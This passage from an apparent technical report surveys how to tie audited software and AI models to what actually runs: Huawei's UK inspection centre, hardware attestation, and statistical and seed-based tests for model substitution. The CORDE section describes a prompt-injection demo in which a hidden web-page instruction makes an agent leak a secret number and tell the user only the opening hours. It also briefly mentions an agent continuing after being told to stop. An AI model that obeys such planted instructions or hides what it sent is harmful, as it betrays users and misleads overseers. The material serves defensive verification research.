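Huawei's builds were too complicated for the centre to reproduce a binary exactly, so the British set a lower target called binary equivalence. The centre's binary could differ from Huawei's as long as engineers could explain every difference. For example, a different date in the file's header is harmless, but a few hundred different bytes in the code that checks passwords could be the result of another compiler setting or a backdoor. Engineers have to find out which, so equivalence takes much longer to check than an exact match.

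Two binaries can match exactly and still be insecure. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly inserts a backdoor into the programs it builds. If the manufacturer and the inspector both use that compiler, their binaries will match and both will be compromised. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* notes that a proven link between source and binary gives no assurance of quality or security.

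### Why the inspectors could not do it

The centre first tried to show binary equivalence in 2011. It failed at the first step because Huawei's delivery team had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. The team may have done this innocently, to reduce the amount of code, but nobody could rebuild the product from what it sent. In December 2016, Huawei committed to supplying all the code. It redelivered the code during 2017, and every new package contained more than the one it replaced.

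The next attempts failed at the second and third steps. Huawei's build machines contained remnants of earlier builds. Some of its tools gave different results from the same input, and components with identical version numbers differed significantly. The centre had described many of these faults in 2016, but Huawei rejected the findings.

Engineers from both sides then worked on four pilot products. By early 2018 they could repeatably build one of them, a piece of equipment for broadband networks, and the inspectors had matched its binary to its source. The board expected operators to install this version soon, but they never could because it depended on other software versions that British networks did not have.

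### The board's conclusions, 2018 to 2020

The HCSEC Oversight Board advised in 2015, and again in its *2016 Annual Report*, that the centre's work sufficiently mitigated the risks to national security, although the inspectors had not yet matched any product's source code to its binary. The board's *Annual Report 2018* lowered that assessment to "limited assurance", partly because nobody could trace the code the inspectors examined to the equipment the operators used.

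| Report | Product evaluations in the previous year | Matching code to binaries | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 27 | One of four pilot products builds repeatably | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 39 | Checks on the other three pilots unfinished | Limited assurance; no material progress by Huawei |
| 2020 | 42 | Eight builds verified | Limited assurance; limited progress by Huawei |

The eight builds were an advance because they gave the inspectors confidence that they had examined those particular products. But Huawei had achieved them through a special project for Britain, and its ordinary build process still did not produce the evidence, so the NCSC doubted that the improvement would last. The centre also had extra work because Britain's four mobile operators used five versions of one 5G base station, and it had to analyse each one.

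The board used "limited assurance" to mean that it could not be confident of managing the risks from Huawei's equipment in the long term. The board was not saying that British networks were unsafe at the time.

### The case for and against the centre

The centre found many serious defects. It reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018 and significantly more in 2019. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. A later release had only six copies, but still contained code with ten publicly known weaknesses, some dating from 2006.

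In the same product, Huawei's programmers had redefined some safe functions for copying memory so that they called unsafe ones. Someone reading the code would have seen a safe function. The inspectors also analysed the binary from one of the product's circuit boards and found that about 11 per cent of the direct calls to memory-copying functions went to unsafe versions. This is a good reason to examine the running software as well as the source.

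Operators could use these findings to protect their networks. The government also learned enough about the equipment to tell Huawei how to repair it, and did so in one case in 2019. Huawei paid for the centre and held the deputy chair, but the board still agreed unanimously on reports that severely criticised the company. This compares well with SOC 2 audits, where the client also pays, seemingly because a government agency directed the inspectors and the board published the results.

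The number of defects does not show that Huawei's equipment was worse than its competitors', because the NCSC had no comparable arrangement with any other supplier. Nor does it show much about sabotage. The agency did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Huawei (2019) claimed that the 2019 report confirmed there were no "backdoors" in its equipment, but the report could not have confirmed this, because the inspectors did not know whether the code they had read was the code running on the equipment.

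The main argument against the centre is that for most of its first decade it could not give the end-to-end assurance that was part of its purpose. It also had little power to make Huawei improve. The government had demanded proper control of the build process in 2010, and the board was still reporting faults in it ten years later. In 2018 Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better software engineering, but the NCSC saw no credible plan for the money. When Huawei repaired a set of critical weaknesses in its broadband equipment in 2019, it added a command that could switch off the product's protective checks.

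On balance, the centre was worth having. It gave Britain a much better understanding of its networks, and the board lowered its assurance when the evidence did not support it, although it should have done so sooner.

American sanctions then made it harder for the centre to obtain testing tools, so in November 2020 Huawei moved it to a separate subsidiary that was not on the sanctions list. Huawei also began replacing American components, and the NCSC feared that it could no longer give enough assurance about some products. In July 2020 the government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027. It has since replaced the oversight board with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

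### Oracle and TikTok

The United States considered a different design for TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In 2022 TikTok began routing its American traffic through servers belonging to Oracle, an American software and cloud company. Under a plan called Project Texas, Oracle would inspect the source code, compile the app itself and deliver it to the app stores. Because Oracle would build the app, it would not have to check its binary against one built by TikTok. Oracle would also control the gateways through which data could leave the protected American systems.

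This would have solved the problem that the inspectors in Banbury could not, but Oracle would still have had to understand the code it was compiling. In court papers in 2024, the Justice Department said that TikTok had about two billion lines of code and that Oracle expected a full review to take three years. The government never accepted the plan, partly because it doubted that anyone could monitor compliance. Congress passed a law banning TikTok unless ByteDance sold the app's American business, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

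TikTok had carried out parts of the plan anyway, but Oracle does not appear to have published any results comparable to the British board's reports. A gateway can check only the data that passes through it, and the Wall Street Journal reported in January 2024 that managers sometimes told staff to share American users' data with ByteDance colleagues outside the official channels.

In January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's American data protection, recommendation algorithm and content moderation. ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent, and Oracle became one of three lead investors with 15 per cent each. Oracle also stores the data, helps review the source code and audits whether the venture keeps its security commitments. Oracle therefore supplies, partly owns and checks the same business, so it is hard to call it a third party under ISO/IEC's definitions.

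### Tying an AI service to what the checker examined

The British inspectors had to check that the source code they were shown matched the software in use. Anyone verifying an AI service has the same problem with its source code, weights, prompts and configuration. Reproducible builds can link the source code to the programs on the servers, but they don't cover the weights, prompts or configuration.

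An outside checker cannot realistically rebuild the weights of a large model, because repeating the training would cost far too much and probably give slightly different numbers. The checker can instead compare fingerprints of the tested and served weights. However, developers often compress a model before serving it by storing its weights as less precise numbers, which changes the fingerprint. The checker then has to repeat the compression and compare the results, or evaluate the compressed model separately.

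Verifying a prompt requires a fingerprint of its final text, as the case of Grok's old instructions showed. Configuration includes routing rules, filter thresholds and compiler settings, and a version name does not identify any of them. For example, Huawei components with the same version number differed, and in 2025 requests from customers who selected Claude Sonnet 4 could reach servers set up for another purpose.

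AI developers can also change prompts and routing much more often than telephone companies replace base station software, so a special project like Huawei's would be out of date before it finished. The developer's release system therefore has to produce the fingerprints automatically, and inspection or remote attestation has to confirm them on the live machines. The source code, weights, prompt and configuration must all match on the same server at the same time.

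## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and hardware attestation

In June 2024 Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The inspectors in Banbury spent years trying to match the code they had read to the equipment in use. Apple has tried to have every customer's device make a similar comparison automatically before it sends a request.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that a server has to see the text of a user's question because a model cannot process it encrypted. Outside researchers usually have no way to check a company's promise not to log that text. A new version of the service might start logging by accident, or an administrator might copy private data while repairing a fault. Apple relies on remote attestation to address these problems, in which a chip signs a statement about which software it has loaded.

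### From a software release to the user's phone

Suppose the nurse asks her paracetamol question on an iPhone, and the phone needs the larger model.

Before that, Apple computes a hash of the code in each release, a fingerprint like the ones used to compare binaries. The hash of the software that a machine loads is called a measurement. Apple records the measurements in a transparency log, a public record in which anyone can detect whether an entry was later changed or removed.

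Apple also takes high-resolution images of the components of each server, which it calls a node, during manufacturing, then seals the node and activates a tamper switch. Apple inspects the node again at the data centre, where an observer from outside the company monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for keys held in the node's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor designed so that nobody can copy the keys out of it.

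When the node starts, it loads only code that Apple has signed and approved for that node, and nobody can add code while the node is running. The node produces a signed statement of its measurements, which the phone can link to the node's public encryption key.

The phone then receives a short list of available nodes. It checks each node's certificate and compares the measurements with the releases in the log. It encrypts the question so that only nodes that pass both checks can read it. If an Apple employee installed an unlisted version on a node to copy conversations to a file, the phone would not send the question to that node. The load balancers between the phone and the node have no key, so they cannot log the text.

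Apple also tries to stop anyone from steering a particular person's requests to a compromised node. The requests pass through another company's relay, which hides the phone's IP address, and carry single-use credentials that do not identify the user.

After answering, the node deletes the question and the answer. It has no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose logging. The only measurements and log entries that can leave it are of kinds Apple has specified in advance. The node discards the encryption key for its data storage at every restart, which makes anything left there unreadable.

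### How the log proves that an entry is in it

A transparency log typically uses a Merkle tree, a structure that lets a reader check one entry without downloading all the others. Suppose a log has eight entries. The log's software hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four. It repeats this to get two hashes and finally one, called the root, which the operator signs. Altering an entry changes its hash and every hash above it, including the root.

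To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes:

1. The hash of entry 4. The reader computes the hash of entry 3 and combines it with this one to get the hash for entries 3 and 4.
2. The hash for entries 1 and 2. Combining it with the previous result gives the hash for entries 1 to 4.
3. The hash for entries 5 to 8. Combining it with the previous result gives the root.

If the result equals the signed root, entry 3 is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries needs 20 hashes.

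Researchers can also use the tree to check whether someone has rewritten old entries. If the log grows from eight entries to 16, the old root becomes the hash of the new tree's left half. A researcher who kept the old root can combine it with the hash of the right half, and the result should equal the new root.

An operator could still keep two logs that each pass these tests, and show one to phones and the other to researchers. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) calls this a split view. An ordinary transparency log relies on outsiders to detect it, either readers who compare what they have received or independent witnesses.

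### What researchers can inspect

Apple opened the system to researchers in October 2024. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, anyone with a suitable Mac can download the software for each release, check the log's consistency and run the release in a simulated node. Researchers can also modify the software to investigate it. Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious kind of remote attack, and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation does not cover.

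Apple gives these researchers the binaries that the phones accept, but the source code for only some components. Binaries are much harder to read than source code, so the researchers have the opposite problem to the inspectors in Banbury. If Apple published all the source code, researchers could use a reproducible build to check that it produces those binaries.

Researchers may also have to wait to examine a release, because Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update becomes available. A version that leaked data could therefore serve users for weeks before anyone outside Apple could examine it. The log would preserve evidence of what had run, which should discourage deliberate misconduct but would not undo the leak.

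The simulated node runs demonstration models, so it is better suited to testing Apple's privacy claims than the quality of its answers.

Apple also commissions an audit of how it prepares and protects the nodes. The auditor issues a SOC 3 report, a shorter counterpart to the SOC 2 report, and Apple publishes a new one every three months. The audit is useful because an attestation can't show that Apple gave certificates only to genuine, untampered machines. But Apple again pays the auditor, and it notes that the auditor gives no assurance about Apple's AI services.

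### The move to Google's data centres

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud, using Intel processors and NVIDIA's AI chips. Both provide trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas of a processor that isolate code and data from the machine's operator. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Apple still controls the software and that its devices will trust only software it has approved.

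Because the machines are now in another company's buildings, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation depends on at least two independent chip vendors. Google Cloud says it and Apple have also developed open-source software that runs on the host machines and that outsiders can inspect.

Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so users in the first weeks may have had less protection than the finished design is meant to provide.

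### What an attestation proves

An attestation proves that a machine with a recognised key loaded software with certain measurements, but not that the software is safe. A program that sent every conversation to the operator could produce a valid attestation. As Shiina and colleagues point out, running a program in a TEE does not by itself restrict what it sends over the network or writes to disk. Somebody still has to read the code and decide whether it does what the company claims.

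An attestation also covers only what the designers chose to measure. If they measure the inference program but load the system prompt afterwards from an unmeasured file, the attestation will be the same whichever prompt the model receives. The same is true of weights, routing rules and filter thresholds loaded this way.

The user also has to trust the chip's maker. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's review of Apple's announcement, argues that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys. Apple designs the chips used in its own data centres, issues the certificates and makes the phone that checks them. The design therefore protects users much better against a dishonest administrator than against deception by Apple itself. Requiring two independent vendors, as Apple does for some components at Google, reduces this problem.

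An attestation is only as trustworthy as the hardware that signs it, and researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of particular chips, sometimes with physical access to the machine.

### Google's and WhatsApp's systems

Google and Meta have built similar services. Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips for features on its phones. WhatsApp's Private Processing, which Meta announced in April 2025, lets people use AI on their messages, for example to summarise unread ones, without giving Meta access to the text.

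The consultancy NCC Group reviewed Google's system between April and September 2025. It found that timing differences at the relay that hides users' internet addresses might reveal who had sent a request. Google considered the risk low because many people use the system at once. NCC Group also found three weaknesses in the attestation software, which Google was working to fix when the review became public. It concluded that the design greatly limited the exposure of user data unless Google as an organisation decided to expose it. Trail of Bits had raised much the same reservation about Apple.

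Meta hired both NCC Group and Trail of Bits. Before launch, Trail of Bits found faults in WhatsApp's system that were serious enough to defeat the system's privacy guarantees. One fault was that the protected machine accepted settings that the attestation did not measure, which could have let an insider change how the attested software behaved. Meta fixed these faults.

Meta's case is the stronger evidence that outside review is useful, because the auditors found serious faults in time for the company to fix them. It also shows that a system can produce a valid attestation and still fail to provide what it guarantees. In both cases, the company hired its own reviewers.

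### Attestation for customers of commercial APIs

Apple, Google and WhatsApp each control the app that checks the server. A business that uses a model through an API instead needs an attestation from the provider and must verify it with the business's own software. Shiina and colleagues cite a Microsoft service, Azure AI Confidential Inferencing, as an example of this technology. They say similar efforts are under way at OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that API customers cannot yet assume a provider offers attestation.

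Ansari's feasibility taxonomy of September 2026 helps explain how a technology can be available even though most customers don't have it. He rates a mechanism "currently deployable" if its commercial foundation is in production at one major provider, even if other providers don't offer it or it doesn't give enough assurance for regulation. His list of threats includes a deployer that subverts attestation.

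The deployer may be a different company from the developer. If a hospital buys its chatbot from a reseller, an attestation from the developer's servers will not show what the reseller's servers do. The reseller might change a nurse's question or send it to another model.

### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses attestation to link a model's test results to the model that people use. Suppose an auditor has a secret set of questions about drug doses. The developer does not want to share its weights, and the auditor does not want to share the questions, because the developer could train the model to answer them.

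In this design, a TEE first attests to the program it has loaded. The developer and the auditor then each send it their encrypted material. The program runs the test and publishes only the overall score and a signed statement containing hashes of the weights, the test code and the questions. The statement goes into a transparency log.

When the model goes into service, another TEE compares the hash of its weights with the hash in the log and stops if they differ. The user gets a signed record with each answer that identifies the model, its score, the question and the answer. A nurse who received an answer recommending a dangerous dose could give that record to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something.

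The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the results with those from an unprotected GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs such models.

| Measure | In the enclave | On an unprotected GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the weights | 4 bits | 16 bits |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test | 51.4 per cent | 58.9 per cent |
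| Toxic answers on the ToxicChat test | 2.4 per cent | 2.6 per cent |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

At these prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives a ratio of 21.7, but its figures yield that ratio only for ordinary processors without an enclave. Much of the cost comes from using ordinary processors instead of GPUs, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that suitable GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

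The researchers had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave. Their design can prove that a compressed model came from a particular full-size one, and they treat an audit of the compressed model as a valid approximation for both. But proving where the compressed model came from does not show that the two models give similar answers. The two models' scores on the general-knowledge test differed by 7.5 points, although other settings also differed. It would be safer to apply a score only to the version that was tested.

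The parties also have to trust the hardware vendor, in this case Amazon, which runs the cloud as well. They could repeat the audit on several vendors' hardware, so that users could rely on whichever vendor they trusted. But this would put the weights and questions in more places, and a single broken TEE could expose them.

### Privacy promises and safety logs

A service that keeps no conversations also keeps little evidence of misuse or failure. Anthropic's engineers were slow to diagnose the 2025 faults partly because privacy rules restricted which conversations they could read. Apple's engineers would have no past conversations to read. Apple's preset metrics might still reveal a routing fault, but they would be unlikely to show that answers had become slightly worse.

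Developers of the most capable models have another reason to keep records. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some serious risks can be seen only across several interactions. People may probe the safeguards repeatedly, coordinate through several accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. An AI agent may also keep going after its user has told it to stop.

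According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic responded by introducing a 30-day data retention policy for business customers who want to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. But a hospital or bank may have promised its patients or customers that no outside company will keep their information.

In August 2026, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Conversations stay on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's infrastructure if encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across conversations and send OpenAI only the category and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI staff cannot read the conversation even after an alert. As one exception, OpenAI retains images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires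 it to report such material.

Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction. Under a planned programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers with a no-retention policy would keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 without Anthropic retaining any data.

These arrangements give the customer control of the evidence. Customers can share a conversation to appeal against an alert, but a guilty customer has good reason to refuse. OpenAI would then have only a category and a severity score to act on, and it would struggle to measure how often its alerts are wrong. An outside investigator would face the same difficulty.

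Even a small signal reveals something about the conversation, and Shiina and colleagues note that the total disclosed over repeated reviews remains an open problem. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that encryption and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access to conversations. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges.

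### Recording every disclosure

In November 2026 Shiina and colleagues at the company Acompany proposed a different compromise. Their system, CORDE, keeps a user's data inside a TEE by default. Before any of it can go to the provider or another company, the system must record the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can read. They call this principle "confine or declare".

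The model and the log run in separate TEEs. Before sending anything, the user's software checks the attestation of the service running the model and confirms which log that service writes to. The service sends data out only after the log has confirmed the record. Because the log has its own signing key, the user can later verify that the records came from that log and not from a second one created to mislead them.

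The log numbers each user's entries consecutively so that the user can detect missing ones. When the user requests the entries, the log signs the latest number together with a fresh random value from the user, so nobody can pass off an old reply as new. If the latest number is seven and the user receives only six entries, one is missing. This gives log completeness for disclosures, provided that the software cannot send data out without making an entry.

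The researchers demonstrated the system with invented data. A user gave an AI agent a secret reference number, told it not to share the number, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the number to another address. The agent sent it and told the user only the opening hours, but the log contained the outgoing request, including the number. A second agent then examined the conversation inside the TEE and reported the cause to the provider without revealing the number.

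On 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that use other software, recording the disclosures increased the average time per task from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44 per cent. All 13,402 requests the agents sent matched a record in the log. The percentage is low partly because the model was slow. The recording took about 0.8 seconds per task, which would add about 5 per cent if the rest of the work were ten times faster. The agent completed only 13 per cent of the tasks, with or without CORDE, so the test shows little about how the system would perform with a more capable agent.

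CORDE records a leak but does not prevent it, and the record helps only if someone reads it. The researchers assume that the provider will not hide information in a coded message, because the message would remain in the log for others to examine. They also trust the inference program to keep users' data separate and not to send it elsewhere. In their tests, the system blocked disclosures when recording failed, but they do not claim a formal security proof. If enough of the log's machines fail at once, users can lose access to the records.

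The proposal also complicates safety monitoring, because users can read every record about their own data, including alerts sent to the provider. An honest customer could see exactly what the provider had learned, but someone trying to misuse the model would also learn that the system had detected the attempt.

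## Tests of which model an API serves

Most customers of commercial APIs cannot yet get an attestation of what a server has loaded, so researchers have looked for other evidence of which model answers a request. One test compares an API's answers with those of a reference model, a trusted copy of the model the provider claims to serve. If the provider cooperates, a checker can also recompute individual answers or ask for a mathematical proof that the provider ran the right model.

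Many companies serve open-weight models, which anyone can download. A provider can cut its costs by secretly answering with a smaller model than the one it advertises, or by quantising the advertised one, which means compressing its weights, for example from 16 bits each to 4.

### Llama endpoints in 2024

An endpoint is an address at which a provider serves a particular model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven of the endpoints gave answers that were statistically incompatible with the weights Meta had released.

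The researchers gave each endpoint the opening words of 25 Wikipedia passages in five languages and asked it to continue each passage ten times. They did the same with Meta's weights, then compared the two sets of continuations character by character. For the smaller models, they also used coding problems and general instructions as prompts.

Suppose two reference answers to the same prompt match at 30 per cent of character positions on average, and so do two answers from the endpoint. If the endpoint runs the same model with the same settings, a reference answer and an endpoint answer should also match at about 30 per cent of positions. If they match at only 25 per cent, the distance between the two sets of answers is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.10. Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy. To find out whether chance could explain it, the tester computes the distance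 for many pairs of samples from the reference model alone.

Gao and colleagues flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights, so they did not penalise providers for using the common 16-bit format. They repeated each test on ten sets of samples and counted it as failed only if at least half of the repeats failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

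All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Every endpoint from Azure, Deepinfra, Together and Anyscale passed. Liang is a co-founder of Together, but the researchers say they shared nothing with any provider before publication. These results are out of date, because Anyscale withdrew its endpoints that August and the other companies may have changed theirs many times since.

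A failed test does not show why the answers differ. The provider may have quantised the model, trained it further, added a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written), or made a mistake in the software that picks words. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the output. Perplexity's answers varied less than the reference model's. In one example, its three continuations of a passage about a book all named the same publisher and year, while the reference model's all differed. A server that ignored the requested temperature could produce this pattern, but so could other changes.

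In simulations, the test detected quantised and watermarked models about 77 per cent of the time. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that, for a smaller model, the test caught quantisation in fewer than 20 per cent of trials and usually in about 5 per cent. The distance between two copies of the same model could also be large even when a reputable provider ran one of them, because inference programs differ. The 11 endpoints that the 2024 study found to differ from the reference may therefore not all be cases of substitution.

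### Resellers and gateways in 2026

Many customers now reach models through intermediaries such as OpenRouter, which passes each request on to one of several providers. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) used OpenRouter to test 165 models with trivial requests, such as naming a random number between 1 and 100. Bruckner gave each model ten such tasks in four languages, which took about 326,000 requests and cost $34 in total. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ. In 30 trials in English, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

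The method wrongly rejected 7.3 per cent of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3 per cent of substitutes at the threshold where the two error rates are equal. That is accurate enough for cheap screening but not for accusing a provider of serving the wrong model. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints served the wrong model, the test would flag about 46 of them and about 69 of the others, so three in five flagged endpoints would be serving the right model. The method was less accurate when the reference answers came from a different provider.

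Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. In ten pairs, the answers differed more than those of the most similar 5 per cent of pairs of different models. He overstates this result when he says the ten pairs differ more than two distinct models typically do, because his threshold is below the typical distance between models. He found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was statistically indistinguishable from an open-weight Qwen model. He does not allege fraud in any of these cases, and notes that updated weights or permitted quantisation could explain such results. His method cannot test models that always reason before they answer.

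*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at Tencent, covers six companies that serve a DeepSeek model. The researchers sent 12 fixed prompts 50 times each to every company and to DeepSeek itself, then compared the answers with the word probabilities that DeepSeek's own API reports. The answers from all six companies differed significantly from those probabilities, while DeepSeek's did not. Tencent competes with some of these companies in cloud computing, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the test. The researchers caution that text alone cannot show what changed or whether the change was deliberate. The size of the differences had little relation to the services' scores on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, so the differences did not necessarily make the answers worse.

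Honest providers vary a great deal. They choose different temperatures, exclude unlikely words, penalise repetition or add a default system prompt, usually without documenting it. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that tolerates these differences and looks for partial substitution, in which a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. It works in three steps:

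1. The tester sends 200 prompts once each, then runs the advertised model locally to calculate how improbable each answer is under that model.
2. The tester adjusts the temperature in this calculation until the answers as a group are about as improbable as they should be. This removes most differences that affect every answer.
3. The tester counts the answers that are still far too improbable and compares the count with a limit. The limit comes from running the model locally under 16 to 19 honest configurations. In the test with short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, it was 7 out of 200.

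An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took up to eight minutes on one GPU. Across 26 endpoints that the researchers believed served the advertised model, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. The table shows how often the test detected a substitution when the advertised model was Qwen3.8-27B and 10 per cent of the requests went to another model.

| Substitute | Short answers | Longer answers with default settings |
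|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative that uses only part of its weights for each token | 73 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33 per cent | 69 per cent |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42 per cent | 0 per cent |

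The previous release is the hardest substitute to detect, although using a model of the same size would probably save a provider little money. When Mei and colleagues allowed for the same honest variation in Gao and colleagues' test, the test never detected 10 per cent substitution. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the older test was designed to find endpoints whose answers differ throughout.

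The researchers simulated the substitutions by mixing real answers from the substitutes with locally generated ones. They also relied partly on the providers' own documentation to class endpoints as honest, so the 26 could include a provider that lied consistently.

### How many random checks are enough

If a provider sends 5 per cent of requests to another model, and a checker can recognise every answer from that model, the chance that *n* random checks all miss the substitution is 0.95ⁿ. This is the same sampling formula as for audits of controls. At *n* = 59 the chance falls below 5 per cent, so the checker has a more than 95 per cent chance of finding at least one diverted answer.

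If the checker recognises only a share *r* of diverted answers, the chance of missing them all rises to (1 − 0.05*r*)ⁿ, so the checker needs many more requests.

| Share of diverted answers the checker recognises | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 59 |
| 50 per cent | 119 |
| 20 per cent | 299 |
| 10 per cent | 598 |
| 1 per cent | 5,990 |

False alarms further increase the number of checks needed. If 1 per cent of honest answers look suspicious, 59 checks of an honest provider have a 45 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm. A checker therefore cannot condemn a provider over a single suspicious answer and has to count how many answers look suspicious, as Mei and colleagues do.

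The calculation also assumes that the provider cannot tell which requests are checks. A provider that recognises the checks will send them to the right model, and no number of checks will expose it. Wu and colleagues point out that a published set of test prompts is easy to recognise and that a secret set may leak or become recognisable with repeated use. Ordinary questions sent from many accounts are harder to spot, but Wu and colleagues do not claim that any test of this kind can catch a provider that always recognises it.

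### Recomputing answers with shared randomness

A checker can learn much more from each answer if the provider shares the random seed used to generate it. A seed is a starting value that always produces the same sequence of random numbers. Many inference programs pick a word by adding a random number from this sequence to each candidate's score and choosing the highest total. A checker who has the model, the prompt, the settings and the seed can therefore work out which word the provider should have picked. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on this method, called Token-DiFR.

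Suppose the reference model gives the word "daily" a score of 2.0 and "total" a score of 1.5, and the seed adds 0.3 and 1.1. The sums are 2.3 and 2.6, so the provider should return "total". A quantised copy might score the words 2.2 and 1.3. Its sums would be 2.5 and 2.4, so it would return "daily". The checker would record a gap of 0.3, the difference between the reference model's sums for the two words.

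Honest providers also produce occasional gaps, because rounding differs between machines. But more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly in the researchers' tests, so an honest provider's average gap is very small. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average on trusted machines.

Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 output tokens, or a few paragraphs of text. AUC measures how well a score separates two groups, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. The researchers measured it at false-alarm rates of up to 1 per cent, because false accusations can do serious harm. Subtler changes took more tokens to detect, and the checker typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 when the provider quantised only the stored calculations from earlier in the conversation.

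The test works best when the checker uses the same chips and software as the provider. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the three models, the standard version of the test could reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the advertised 1.0 with matching equipment, but not when the machines running the model as advertised included different types of chip.

The provider has almost no extra work beyond using an agreed seed. The checker has to run the model, but can process a finished answer all at once, which is several times faster than generating it word by word. For open-weight models, a checker can avoid needing the provider's help by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the random numbers. At ordinary temperatures, a simpler test that needs no shared seed measures how improbable the answers are on average. It needs roughly five to ten times as many samples as the shared-seed test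 to detect quantisation, and a dishonest provider can defeat it by adjusting the temperature.

Shared seeds also help when a provider could recognise test requests and treat them specially. A customer who has kept a prompt, its seed and the answer can give them to a checker weeks later, when the provider can no longer change how it handled the request. The customer loses some privacy because the checker reads the conversation. The checker also needs the full text that reached the model, including any system prompt, which the provider may want to keep secret.

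Karvonen and colleagues propose a second test, Activation-DiFR, in which the provider sends compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. It detected 4-bit quantisation after two tokens. The fingerprints show only that the right model processed the text, so a provider could produce an answer some other way and then run it through the right model to get valid fingerprints. This would save the provider no money, so the weakness matters mainly if the provider wants to control what the answers say.

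These methods could also help a developer check its own service. The researchers, one of whom works at Anthropic, cite the compiler fault that affected Claude in 2025 as a reason for their work. They simulated a fault that made the software pick 1 per cent of tokens at random from the most likely candidates, and Token-DiFR detected it in Llama 3.1 8B from a modest number of tokens.

### Proofs of computation

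A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that an answer follows from its secret weights without revealing them. The provider first publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one set of weights. It then supplies a proof that the model's published design, with those weights, produces the given answer to the given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the calculation.

Producing the proofs is slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. At that rate, the proof for a 500-token answer would take about 15 days. Proof systems also usually restrict the model to whole-number arithmetic, which AI chips handle inefficiently.

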